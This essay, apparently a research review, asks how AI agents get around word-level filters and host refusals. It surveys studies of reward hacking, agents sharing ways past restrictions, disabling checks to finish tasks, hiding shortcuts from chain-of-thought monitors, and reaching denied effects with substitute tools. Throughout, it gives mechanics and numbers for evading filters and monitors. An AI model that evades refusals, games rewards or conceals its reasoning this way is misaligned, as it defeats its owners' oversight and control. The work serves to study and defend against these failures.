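Suppose a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase. Its owner adds a rule against breaking white vases, and the robot breaks a blue one. The owner adds a rule about blue vases, then red ones, and so on. Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, proposed solving this by having the robot treat the rules as examples and work out what they have in common, which is presumably that it shouldn't break vases. Even the first rule requires some learning of this kind, since the robot has to recognise a white vase in any room and any light.

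Armstrong left open whether people could write enough patches for a system to deduce most of the other patches they would want. The system might also learn the wrong lesson, such as how to manipulate the person writing the patches.

In the ten-route example, an agent that acted on the owner's purpose after seeing the first rule or two would abandon all ten routes at once. To do this, it must infer the purpose and give it more weight than whatever made the forbidden route attractive. The inference is probably the easier part for a modern language model, which can often tell what a rule is for by reading it.

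*Governed Individuation* (2026) describes a test of something close to Armstrong's proposal. The system collected refusals from some families of tasks and wrote a general principle in plain language to explain them. It then consulted the principle on other families, whose forbidden items were new to it. With all three models tested, the agents proposed fewer forbidden actions than they did without memory of past refusals.

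So a model can learn something from refusals that carries over to new cases, though it may not be the purpose behind them. A shuffled control, which preserved the set of refused effects, worked as well as the principle on one model and better on the other two. Even a principle from the wrong domain helped. In a second group of tasks, one model's violations fell to zero with the principle but not with the control, as Armstrong would have hoped. The other two models committed too few violations there for a useful comparison. The benefit may come largely from reminding a model that some things are off limits.

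The prospects look worse when training rewards the forbidden behaviour. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) first trained models to follow written rules, then rewarded them for answering harmful requests that the rules forbade. The models still recalled the rules but reasoned that the rules did not apply to the request. Giving a reason for each rule made little difference, although two other studies from 2026 found that explanations help. The earlier training did have some benefit after a different round of training that rewarded cheating on coding tasks. On unrelated text tasks, the rule-trained models then cheated about half as often as a comparison model.

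The simulations by Liu and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their model had the whole series of patches in its prompt, which is the material Armstrong wanted a system to learn from. When the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of the environments, the model was still finding new loopholes at the end. The later loopholes usually yielded less reward, so the patches did reduce what the model could gain. But many of its later plans kept the original mechanism and changed only enough to comply with the patches' wording. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the patches, many of which described how a loophole looked rather than how it worked. The reward must have mattered too, since it encouraged the model to beat its best score while complying with the wording of the patches and gave it no reason to respect their purpose.

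### Goodhart's law

Economists know a more general version of the problem. Discussing monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) recounts that Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. The usual wording today is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

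*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a formal version of the law that suits a filter well. A regulator cares about a goal, *G*, but can observe only a proxy, *M*, and permits any state in which *M* reaches some threshold. For a lexical filter, the proxy is the absence of listed words, which may be an excellent proxy at first. In the ten-route example, the agent initially takes the best route every time, so the wording of that route is a perfect sign of the forbidden effect. After the first rule blocks that wording, the effect happens just as often, but no allowed action contains the listed words.

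Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which a proxy can fail:

- Selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors.
- Selection pushes the system into unfamiliar territory, where the old relationship no longer holds.
- The regulator's own intervention breaks the link between measure and goal.
- Somebody with different goals exploits the measure.

An agent that deliberately plans around a filter is an example of the fourth kind of failure. In their account, such an agent knows the regulator's measure, but an agent that just proposes the next most common command after a refusal may not know it. Its case is closer to the second kind, because the rule has pushed it towards commands that the owner had not seen it use when they wrote the list.

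Goodhart's law predicts that an action's wording will become a worse guide to its effects once a filter relies on it. The example shows that this matters only when some route the list doesn't block is still worth more to the agent than its best permitted alternative. Lengthening the list doesn't help the owner as long as such a route remains, but the list can be imperfect and still be good enough if there isn't one.

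A blocklist can even do harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is counterproductive. Blocking nine of ten routes is merely useless if all ten do equal damage. But if each of the nine blocked routes removes one file and the tenth removes the whole folder, blocking makes the outcome worse, because an agent that would have preferred to remove one file can now only remove the folder.

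### When the argument fails

The argument depends on three assumptions: the agent has many routes to its goal, trying them takes little effort, and the permitted alternative is clearly worse. If any of these is false, a word-level rule may work.

If a customer-service agent can only look up an order, resend it or close a ticket, its owner can examine all three actions and know there are no others. This stops being true if any action has an open-ended part. If the agent can also issue refunds of any size, each amount is a different action, and the agent can also split a large refund into several small ones.

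An allowlist blocks any route that its author failed to foresee. In the ten-route example, an allowlist containing only the permitted alternative blocks all ten routes with one entry, while a denylist needs ten. Arbital recommends the same approach for AI in general, limiting systems to strategies that people have actively approved. The entries have to be narrow, though, because if one of them is a shell, the agent may be able to take all ten routes through it. The owner also loses any useful actions that nobody thought to list.

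**Penalties for refusals.** Suppose each refusal lowers the agent's payoff by 0.35, through lost time or in some other way. Nine refusals lower it by 3.15, which reduces the value of the tenth route from 9.1 to 5.95, slightly less than that of the permitted alternative. An agent that foresaw all nine refusals would not begin. One that didn't foresee them might continue to the tenth route, because stopping wouldn't recover its earlier losses. A host that ends the session after three refusals would stop this second agent, provided the agent tries the best routes first. If training has already taught the agent to begin with the tenth route, it never meets a refusal.

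**A good permitted alternative.** If the permitted action were worth 9.85 instead of 6, the owner would need only two rules, because the agent would prefer that action to the third route, which is worth 9.8. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) provides some evidence that this happens in practice. Tighter restrictions on the test environment cut the share of cheating from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the agents' success rate stayed at about 83%, so the agents evidently replaced the shortcuts with honest work. They had seldom cheated even before the restrictions, which also suggests that they found honest work nearly as attractive as cheating.

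Thaman found a more gradual effect than the all-or-nothing pattern in the ten-route example. The most effective single restriction reduced cheating by 41.5%, and the full set reduced it by 87.7%. The two patterns are compatible because each task has its own routes and its own honest alternative. The restriction that finally changes the outcome therefore comes at a different point in each task, and total cheating falls bit by bit as the owner adds restrictions. However, Thaman tested limits on access and on the evaluation process, not lists of words.

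The strongest counterexample is a keyword filter described in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). During training, a coding model learned to look up existing fixes for the bugs it was supposed to repair. Its developers had removed the obvious sources of those fixes, but in the later stages of training the model found many new ways to reach them. Cutting off the network wasn't practical because the model needed it for legitimate work. So the developers blocked any tool call that contained both a link to a code repository and a keyword associated with network access, and told the model what had been blocked. When they inspected the model's attempts by hand, they found the cheating "effectively eliminated".

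Two features of this case probably explain the success. Most of the routes the model had been using needed both a link and a network tool, so a single rule covered most of them. The model could also earn its reward honestly, by repairing the bug, and it was getting better at this. Its average attempt grew from 50 turns to 130 during training, which the developers interpret as a new ability to sustain long tasks. The evidence for the result is weaker than the wording suggests, because people reading a model's attempts will mostly notice the kinds of cheating they already know. But even if a few routes survived, the model had little reason to search for them once honest work earned nearly as much reward as cheating.

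## How quickly would a software agent adapt?

On Instagram, the odds that a post carried a heavily altered tag took about 17 weeks to double. A Roblox player whose message the filter has masked may try again within a minute or two. In both cases, people want other people to read what they write. A software agent works under different conditions, most of which make it adapt faster.

### What carries over from people

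A variant of a banned word is useless until other people understand it. This limits how far the spelling can drift from the original, and it slows adoption, because a new tag reaches few readers until enough of them know it. A software agent's command only has to run, and a new variant works as well on first use as it does later. The agent therefore doesn't have to wait for others to learn the variant, which is the slowest part of human adaptation.

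A reader can usually work out what a misspelled word should be, but a misspelled command normally produces an error. An agent therefore can't get far by distorting a blocked command a little more each time. It needs a different command that already works, or a series of steps that has the same effect.

Agents also find out sooner than people whether an attempt has worked. Weibo could take hours to delete a post, and the author still had to notice. An agent usually receives the host's refusal within seconds, as the next item in its conversation. If each attempt takes ten seconds, an agent can make 20 in a little over three minutes, while a person who learns once a day whether a post has survived needs almost three weeks.

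A lack of memory can slow an agent's adaptation. People remember what got through and tell each other, but many agents start every session with no record of earlier ones, so an agent that found a way past a filter yesterday may have to find it again today. This helps the owner only as long as nothing carries information between sessions. Some hosts save notes from one session to the next, and training can turn a successful workaround into a habit.

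Agents can also share workarounds. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 71 mathematical conjectures to 100 agents running its Gemini model. One agent found a way to exploit the grading software, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. About 14% of the agents cheated, against their instructions, and a quarter of all the agents reported the cheating.

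DeepMind's agents were working as a group, but agents may also find a way to communicate that nobody intended. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes about 18,000 posts that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left on an obscure German wiki in June. Their task was to look things up, and they were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. They used the wiki to ask for answers, pool results and share ways past their restrictions, so an owner could not have counted on each agent starting afresh. The activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out.

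Attempts are therefore a better unit than days for comparing people with agents, or one agent with a hundred. The count has to include the attempts of every agent that shares its results.

### Counting attempts instead of days

Suppose a filter blocks a share *p* of the routes to a forbidden effect, and the agent picks a route at random each time, whatever happened before. The chance that the filter blocks *n* attempts in a row is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. The chance that at least one attempt gets through is therefore:

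1 − *p*ⁿ

| Share of routes blocked | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 27% | 65% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 2% | 10% |

If a filter blocks nine routes in ten, the agent has a 10% chance of getting through on its first attempt, a 27% chance within three attempts, slightly better than an even chance within seven, and an 88% chance within 20. Blocking 99% of routes instead raises the number of attempts needed for an even chance from 7 to 69. At ten seconds an attempt, that delays the agent by about ten minutes.

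The share *p* has to reflect what the agent actually tries. A list of the half-dozen most common commands might stop 99% of a model's first attempts, even though it omits most of the commands in the manual. A list that covers most of the manual could still do badly if it omits a command the model often uses. In Chen and Lin's survey, most denylists missed at least one way to perform the operation they were meant to block, which suggests that *p* is usually below 1. The survey doesn't establish how far below, and the table shows how much depends on that.

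Real attempts are seldom independent. An agent that remembers its refusals during a session won't keep picking the same blocked route. If there are ten routes and the filter blocks nine, an agent that tries each route once has a 30% chance of success within three attempts and is certain to succeed within ten. The formula for independent attempts gives 27% and 65%. The agent would succeed even faster if each refusal included the word that caused it.

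Perhaps more often, attempts are too similar. A model's second idea tends to resemble its first, so the rule that caught one may catch both. Suppose that in half of all tasks the filter blocks everything the model would think of trying, and that in the other half it blocks 80% of attempts. It still blocks 90% of first attempts overall. But after 20 attempts the agent has succeeded in only 49% of tasks, instead of the 88% the formula gives, and it will never get past 50% however many times it tries. Any such variation between tasks makes the agent's chance of success lower than the formula gives for the same average *p*. Running more copies also helps less, since a hundred copies of one model may all think of the same few commands.

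If the host caps refusals by ending the session after the third, an agent facing a 90% filter has the 27% chance of success shown in the table. But the cap applies to each session separately. Seven sessions aimed at the same effect allow 21 attempts in total, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%.

**An agent that stops.** Suppose that after each refusal the agent tries again with probability *r* and otherwise gives up. The chance that it ever gets through is then:

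(1 − *p*) / (1 − *pr*)

If a filter blocks 90% of attempts, an agent that always retries will eventually succeed. An agent that retries after nine in ten blocked attempts succeeds 53% of the time, and one that retries after half of them succeeds 18% of the time. Improving the filter to block 95% of attempts would only lower the 53% to 34%. Making the agent more willing to stop can therefore help more than improving the filter.

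### Two simulations of censored conversation

The formula holds *p* constant, but an agent that learns from refusals will lower it. Two simulations give a rough idea of how fast language models can do this when asked to. In both, models play social platform users who must convey something the platform forbids, while another model supervises. The participants can only talk and have no tools, so they are more like Weibo's users than a coding agent.

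Cai, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the first of these simulations in *Language Evolution for Evading Social Media Regulation via LLM-based Multi-agent Simulation*. Each message went through a keyword filter and then to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which judged whether it broke the rule. In two of the three scenarios, a violation ended the conversation. The supervisor identified the offending text and explained what was wrong with it, and the participants logged these reports. Before the next round, the software prompted them to work out what the supervisor was checking for and revise their approach.

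The second study, *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), used the same two-stage supervisor, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but gave the participants a more complex way to learn. The software kept a pool of up to 20 tactics, favoured those that had worked, sometimes combined two of them, and drew new ones from recent violations. The researchers tested four models and ran 15 trials for each condition. Each trial had 50 rounds of five turns, though the supervisor could end a round early.

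| Scenario | What the supervisor forbade | Change in evasion | Accuracy of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a number, 2024 | Anything related to numbers | GPT-4 reached by round 7 the level GPT-3.5 reached by round 17 | Rose; GPT-4 clearly better |
| Pet trade, 2024 | Talk of trading pets | Stable after about 10 rounds for GPT-4, 25 for GPT-3.5 | Rose |
| Forum on nuclear wastewater, 2024 | Sensitive talk of pollution and politics | Attempts needed for ten replies fell from 27 to 11.68 for GPT-4, and from 102 to 26.68 for GPT-3.5 | Much room for improvement in both |
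| Four-digit password, 2025 | Anything related to numbers | Conversations lasted longer; GPT-4o best, with 84.2 turns in total | Rose but stayed low |
| Pet trade, 2025 | Talk of trading pets | Conversations lasted longer, mostly from gains in the first 10 rounds; GPT-4o best, with 136.2 turns | Rose, to a higher level than in the password game |

The forum results are the easiest to express in the formula's terms. If each attempt was one reply, the supervisor blocked about 63% of GPT-4's attempts in the first round and about 14% after ten rounds. For GPT-3.5, the share fell from 90% to 63%, roughly where GPT-4 had started. A fixed *p* would badly underestimate participants that learn this fast.

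GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from 2022 and 2023, and current models are far more capable, so there is no reason to expect a present-day model to need the same ten or 25 rounds. The stronger model adapted sooner in all three scenarios, and that pattern is more likely to hold.

The improvement in the 2025 results was modest and uneven. If the totals cover one trial of 50 rounds, GPT-4o lasted 136.2 of a possible 250 turns in the pet trade, or 2.7 a round, and 84.2 in the password game, or 1.7 a round. The weakest model, Qwen-turbo, managed about one turn a round in both. In the password game, most models improved until about the twentieth round, got worse for a while and then recovered. Cai and colleagues attribute this to software that kept trying new tactics instead of settling on one. They acknowledge that they ran no formal statistical tests.

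A participant can easily evade the supervisor by saying nothing of substance, so the accuracy figures matter as much as the length of the conversations. In the 2024 pet trade, the buyer had to convey which animal it wanted, and the seller had to convey a time, a place and the people involved. The supervisor was looking for pets, so the seller's details were less risky to mention. Either no facts got across, only the seller's three did, or all four did. In the forum, GPT-3.5 never got beyond avoiding direct mention of the subject.

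In the 2025 study, a round scored zero for accuracy if the supervisor interrupted it, so accuracy rose partly because more conversations reached the end. Better evidence that the meaning survived comes from 40 people who read successful GPT-4o conversations. They gave average scores of at least 3.4 out of 5 on most measures, including how easily they could grasp the underlying meaning. Like the readers in the Weibo homophone experiment, they had been warned, because the researchers had told them that the conversations took place under moderation.

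The participants had to find wording that a partner would understand but the supervisor would not, and those aims conflict. A coding agent doesn't have this problem, because a command that deletes a file does so whether or not anyone else recognises it. This suggests that an agent at a shell could adapt in fewer attempts than the participants needed.

Other features of the simulations would make their results too pessimistic. The participants were assigned to evade, kept notes from round to round, and received the supervisor's reasons for objecting. An ordinary agent has a different assignment and may get only a refusal without a reason. Neither study separates what the keyword filter caught from what the judging model caught, so the results can't show how long a word list alone would have lasted.

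### Adaptation through training

A model can make far more attempts in training than in any session, and it keeps what it learns. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentives. The agent earns a reward for completing its mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor detects that it has broken a safety rule. Let *V* be the reward for completing the mission by breaking the rule, *H* the reward for the best honest attempt, *c* the penalty and *d* the chance of detection. In its simplest form, training favours the violation whenever:

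*V* − *dc* > *H*

In the ten-route example, a charge of 5 was enough to make the agent give up a route worth 10 for an alternative worth 6, but that assumed the monitor detects every violation. If it detects 90% of them, the expected charge is 4.5 and the forbidden route is worth 5.5, so the charge still works. If the agent learns a way of working that the monitor detects only 70% of the time, the route is worth 6.5 and the charge fails, even though the owner hasn't changed anything. This is why Baum argues that more training can make an agent less safe, by improving its ability to evade the monitor.

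Baum offers the analysis as an explanation of this year's Hugging Face incident, in which an AI model carried out an unauthorised cyberattack even though it appeared to understand its safety instructions. Baum argues that this kind of training teaches a model to treat a safety rule as an obstacle rather than a clue to what its developers want. Separate training in good behaviour may not correct this, because a model that can tell the two kinds of training apart can learn to respect the rules in only one.

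The argument applies only while the violation earns more reward than honest work, and that probably stopped being true for the Qwen coding model once it had learned to repair bugs. Including a monitor in the reward also does not always backfire. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) tested a monitor that read a coding model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. With only light optimisation against the monitor, the agents became more capable and better behaved.

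Google reported that during one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also reached the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means a way to earn the reward without doing the task properly. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

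During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run that left the reasoning out of grading, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention them less.

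The model took more shortcuts and still acknowledged most of them, although the share it acknowledged fell from 88.8% to 63.6%. Its use of the vocabulary fell much more, by 61%, so anyone tracking only the vocabulary would have wrongly concluded that it was giving up shortcuts.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes similar incidents at another developer. Redwood Research warns that after such training, observers may see poor behaviour and wrongly conclude that it was unintentional, because the reasoning gives no sign of a plan. Attempts to measure how often agents set out to evade a filter have the same problem if they rely on what the agent wrote about its intentions, since training may already have altered what it writes.

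All this is only indirect evidence about filters on actions. A model can stop mentioning a shortcut and still take it, because the reward never depended on the mention. But an agent that stops proposing any command to delete a file won't delete it, so to get around a filter it has to find a substitute that works, which is harder. Google's penalty also only made some runs less rewarding, while a filter prevents the action. Still, in both cases the reward depends on the result and the check depends on the text, so training will tend to favour a substitute where one exists.

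The closest thing to a timed test of a word list is *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025), which also concerns reasoning. The researchers penalised a small model for using banned strings in its reasoning, and it got around each of three successively longer lists after one to two hours of training. In a second task, only one of three runs succeeded within six hours, even though the training was set up to encourage exploration. The model makes many attempts in those hours. Each update used 256 answers, so 40 updates would involve more than 10,000, while an agent that tried a new command every ten seconds would take over a day to make that many attempts.

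## Do agents get around a refusal without meaning to?

Skaf and colleagues penalised their model for using banned strings, and Cai and colleagues told theirs to evade a supervisor. A working agent usually has no such penalty or instruction. Somebody has asked it to move a file or repair a program, and the host refuses one of the actions it proposes. If the agent then gets the same result another way, it may be defying the refusal or just carrying on with the job.

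### Four reasons for a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous:

- Overeagerness: the agent understands what the user wants but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a login credential it happened to find.
- Honest mistake: the agent misjudges what an action will affect, perhaps taking a shared resource for a test copy.
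- Planted instructions, usually called prompt injection: text in a file, web page or tool result redirects the agent to an attacker's task.
- A goal of its own: the model is misaligned and pursues something that nobody asked for. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice.

An agent that makes an honest mistake doesn't intend to evade the filter, because it doesn't know that what it is doing isn't allowed. When an attacker plants instructions, the attacker intends the evasion, although the agent may carry it out. A misaligned agent could have a lasting reason to defeat a filter.

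Overeagerness is harder to classify as intentional or unintentional. Anthropic says it involves no hostile reasoning, but in one example from the company's incident log, a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent tried again with the check switched off. The agent evidently knew about the check and bypassed it on purpose to help the user. An agent can therefore intend to get around a control even when its user shares all its goals.

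Anthropic's later monitoring found the same kind of behaviour. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Opus 5, in use inside the company, had occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions. The model did this in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored, and did it to further the user's task. In September Anthropic reported the same upper bound for such incidents with another model, Mythos 5.1, and again found no independent goal behind them.

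The percentage is hard to interpret because it covers all completions, most of which presumably don't follow a refusal. If one completion in a thousand followed a refusal, a rate of 0.01% would mean that the agent tried to get around one refusal in ten.

Researchers have also measured overeagerness on harmless tasks. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) ran Claude Code on pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the user had authorised. The agent went beyond its task in 17.1% of runs without that statement and in none with it. *SNARE* (2026) reports a rate of 19.5% across twenty combinations of agent and model, but its scenarios were built to draw the behaviour out, so the everyday rate is probably lower. In these tests the agent had to guess what it was allowed to do, and a refusal from the host should remove that guesswork.

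### A refusal that looks like a fault

Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *From Denial to Detour*, tested what agents do after a refusal when nobody is attacking them. They first read the source code of three hosts: OpenAI's Agents SDK (a toolkit for building agents), Google's Gemini CLI and Codex. All three return a refusal to the model as the result of its tool call, in the same form as an ordinary error, so the model can tell the two apart only by their wording.

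The difference matters because an agent should work around a fault but not a policy. If a storage fault stops an agent from moving a file into a folder, the user will be glad when it copies the file there instead. But if the move was blocked because a policy forbids the file from being in that folder, copying it there defeats the policy.

Lian and colleagues built 43 scenarios involving files, email, payments, cloud access, code and personal records. In each one, the agent's first action fails and a second tool could produce the same effect. They rated 24 of the effects high-risk, including exporting every customer's contact details and switching off multi-factor authentication for a user.

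They then varied the reason given for the failure and whether the agent had a second tool and a hint about it, and kept the rest fixed. The failure message gave a policy denial, a technical fault or no reason. The denials stated openly that the host's policy had refused the action. The agent had no second tool, had one but no hint about it, or had one and saw a hint that named it. The hint was one sentence of ordinary recovery advice, saying that the second tool could do the job if the first was unavailable. It appeared in the failure message or in the result of an unrelated tool.

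Nine models each went through every combination five times, for a total of 23,056 runs. In most of the study, the conversation followed a script up to the failure, and the model then had up to six steps of its own. A program checked the agent's actions to determine whether the agent had reached the effect. The main results cover the 35 scenarios with everyday requests. The hint figures here come from runs where the failure message contained a hint.

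| Model | Reached the denied effect, no hint | Reached the denied effect, with hint | Recovered from a fault, no hint | Recovered from a fault, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 29% | 100% | 38% | 99% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30% | 88% | 67% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 22% | 86% | 50% | 99% |
| GPT-5 nano | 15% | 77% | 65% | 97% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 75% | 53% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 3% | 72% | 17% | 95% |
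| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4% | 46% | 21% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 18% | 17% | 55% | 62% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 6% | 3% | 27% | 43% |

Without a hint, the models still brought about the denied effect in 3% to 30% of runs. All nine switched tools less often after a denial than after a fault, so the word "denied" did restrain them. When the message gave no reason, every model behaved much as it did after a fault. These agents evidently treat an unexplained failure as something to repair, even when the host has blocked the action and returned only a vague error.

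Some of the restraint was a general tendency to give up. GPT-5.4 nano got around only 3% of denials, but it also recovered from only 17% of faults.

With the hint, the share of runs that reached the effect after a denial rose to between 46% and 100% for seven of the nine models. GPT-4o mini no longer usefully distinguished a denial from a fault, reaching the effect in 100% of runs after a denial and 99% after a fault. The hint hardly changed the rates for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek Flash after a denial, though these models also recovered from fewer faults than the others. Kimi K3's rates after a denial and after a fault still differed by 45 percentage points, which shows that a model can tell the two apart even when the advice is identical. Newer models weren't reliably better. The rate after a denial fell from 88% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to 17% for Kimi K3, but it was 75% for GPT-6 Luna, the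 newest of the six OpenAI models in the study.

The hint didn't need to be persuasive. In a follow-up with four models, GPT-6 Luna brought about the denied effect in 76% of runs when another tool's result merely mentioned a related tool, compared with 83% for the full sentence. Higher stakes didn't make the models less likely to get around a denial. Over all 43 scenarios, the nine models together got around 62% of high-risk denials, 60% of medium-risk ones and 48% of the few low-risk ones. Eight of the scenarios had improper requests, such as a user asking the agent to delete the log of that user's own access. The six OpenAI models got around the denial in 40% to 80% of those runs.

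Four of the models also ran without the scripted opening and planned every step themselves. Three of them still got around most of the denials they met, in 55% to 91% of runs, so the script did not cause the workarounds.

Hints like this are common in real policies. Lian and colleagues collected 403 different denial messages from public Gemini CLI policy files, and at least 62 suggested another way to continue. Most of this advice was harmless, such as telling the agent to edit a template instead of a file of secrets. But some messages for security rules suggested another way to do what the rule had just blocked. Following OpenAI's advice to name an alternative in a refusal carries the same risk whenever the owner objects to the command's effect and not just to the command.

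Most of the rules behind those messages were also word-level filters. Of 468 rules that blocked shell commands, 437 matched the start of a command or a pattern in its text.

### Agents that never met the rule

Lian and colleagues repeated the test with real software, connecting OpenAI's Agents SDK to a standard file server and checking the disk afterwards. The user asked the agent to put a list of customers in a folder that an outside vendor copies every night. The host's policy forbade this, but the rule enforcing it covered only the tool for moving files. Each of the three models did ten runs with a hint in the denial and ten without.

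GPT-4o mini tried to move the file in every run and was refused each time. Without the hint, it stopped in all ten runs and told the user that company policy forbade the move. With the hint, it put the file in the vendor's folder in nine of ten runs.

The hint had suggested writing a new file at the destination, but in all nine runs the model copied the file instead, with a tool that neither the hint nor the rule had mentioned. The hint must therefore have done more than reveal a route. It seems to have suggested that the job could still be done, and the model then chose its own method. In the formula for an agent that stops, the hint raised *r*, the chance that the agent tries again.

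The other two models often never tried to move the file. GPT-5.4 nano copied it straight away in 15 of its 20 runs, and GPT-6 Luna did so in 6. The rule didn't cover copying, so the host allowed it. In 10 other runs, GPT-6 Luna declined after reading a note about the vendor's access, before trying any tool that writes files. In the 9 runs where the host refused a move by either model, the file stayed out of the folder.

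Together, the three models put the file in the vendor's folder in 30 of 60 runs. In 21 of those 30, the host had refused nothing, so the agents can't have been evading a refusal. In those runs, they happened to prefer a tool that the rule's author hadn't thought of.

Lian and colleagues then widened the rule to cover every tool that could write to the folder. The wider rule held in all 60 runs, and the agents still recovered from most faults. The host refused every attempt to copy the file, but the agents had not become more cautious. GPT-4o mini tried to copy it in all ten runs with the hint, GPT-5.4 nano tried to copy it directly in 12 of its 20 runs, and GPT-6 Luna did so in 8 of its 20.

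The wider rule could cover every route because the file server, unlike a shell, offers a list of tools short enough to read in full.

### What the host can change

In the last part of the study, Lian and colleagues tried several remedies on four of the models, three that had followed the hint and one, DeepSeek Flash, that had resisted it. They measured how often the agents reached a denied effect in the 24 high-risk scenarios and how often they recovered from a fault in the everyday scenarios. Every failure message began with a hint, which some remedies removed.

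| What the host did | Reached a denied high-risk effect | Recovered from a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63% | 83% |
| Removed hints from every failure | 18% | 34% |
| Removed hints from denials only | 18% | 82% |
| Remembered denied effects | 0% | 81% |
| Removed hints from denials and remembered denied effects | 0% | 82% |
| Told the agent not to reach a denied result another way | 39% | 71% |
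| Gave the same rule, but allowed recovery from faults | 46% | 80% |
| Labelled denials more fully and explained the label | 44% | 77% |
| Had a second model review each action | 7% | 9% |

Removing the hint from denials had almost no downside, because the host can distinguish its own refusals from faults. The change works only for denials the host writes. If a tool checks permissions itself and writes its own refusal, the host may not be able to tell that the message is a refusal.

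The remaining 18% came from agents that found the second tool without help. To stop them, the host kept a memory of each denied effect and refused any later action that would produce it. This brought the rate to zero, but only by design, because the host recognised each effect with a test that the researchers had written for that scenario. The memory doesn't protect an owner who has no such test. In the trial, it never blocked a recovery from a fault, and once the hints were removed, it blocked actions in 15% of the denial runs instead of 61%.

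Another gap in the memory is that it records only what the host has already refused. The trial could not reveal this gap because every denial run began with a refusal. In the test on real software, the memory would have done nothing about the 21 files that agents copied without triggering the rule. A host that can recognise an effect well enough to record it could also refuse it the first time.

Instructions were a weaker remedy. GPT-4o mini still reached a denied result another way in 85% of the high-risk runs when a rule explicitly prohibited it. A second copy of GPT-4o mini, which reviewed each action, stopped most of the forbidden actions but blocked nearly as large a share of legitimate recoveries. Claude Code's auto mode also instructs the agent not to work around a denial, but after three denials in a row or 20 in total, the host stops the model and brings in a person, or ends the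 process if nobody is there.

These rates may not hold for the strongest agents. All nine models were low-cost ones from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and three of them (the two Luna models and DeepSeek Flash) ran with reasoning switched off. A model that reasons before acting might notice that the hint doesn't fit a denial, or it might find more ways around one. Each scenario in the main study also offered just one alternative, so the 3% to 30% without a hint could be higher for an agent with a shell. The comparison between runs with and without the hint is much more reliable than any single rate, because those runs differed by only one sentence.

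### Repair as a habit

Agents cross boundaries in much the same way when nobody has refused them anything. Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Recovery gone too far*, studied what agents do after an ordinary fault, such as reaching a service's limit on calls. Lian and colleagues report that the agents' substitute action went beyond the task in 23% to 97% of the risky scenarios, for instance by removing another programmer's work. Wang and colleagues left the agents to infer the boundary from the state of whatever they were about to change, while in Lian and colleagues' study the host stated it. The ranges in both studies reached similarly high rates, which suggests that the drive to finish the task matters more than any attitude to refusals.

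In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) studied tasks with a protective step, such as backing up a file before changing it or scanning a report before uploading it. When they made that step fail, agents went ahead without the protection in 41 of 249 runs, or about 16%. When they put faults in random places instead, agents did so in 9 of 247 runs. Agents still completed the task in 39 of these 50 unprotected runs, so a user who checked only the result would have noticed nothing wrong.

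In another experiment, Ma and colleagues found 68 runs in which the agent kept planning the unprotected action after receiving a genuine message that the protection was missing. They assume an attacker causes the faults, but the attacker gives the agent no instructions, and an ordinary outage would look the same to the agent.

Agents don't switch tools after every failure, but they switch more often when the failure is permanent. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven openly available models a normal tool and a risky one that the prompt warned against. In some runs the normal tool worked after one retry, and in others it never worked again. Permanent failure raised the use of the risky tool in 18 of 21 combinations of model and subject and lowered it in none. On cybersecurity tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash never used the risky tool when a retry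 worked, but used it in 42 of 102 runs when the failure was permanent, always after the normal tool had failed.

As in the example of the ten routes, much depended on what the agent was still permitted to do. A short wait was a good alternative, but after a permanent failure the agent could only leave the task unfinished, as is the case after most refusals.

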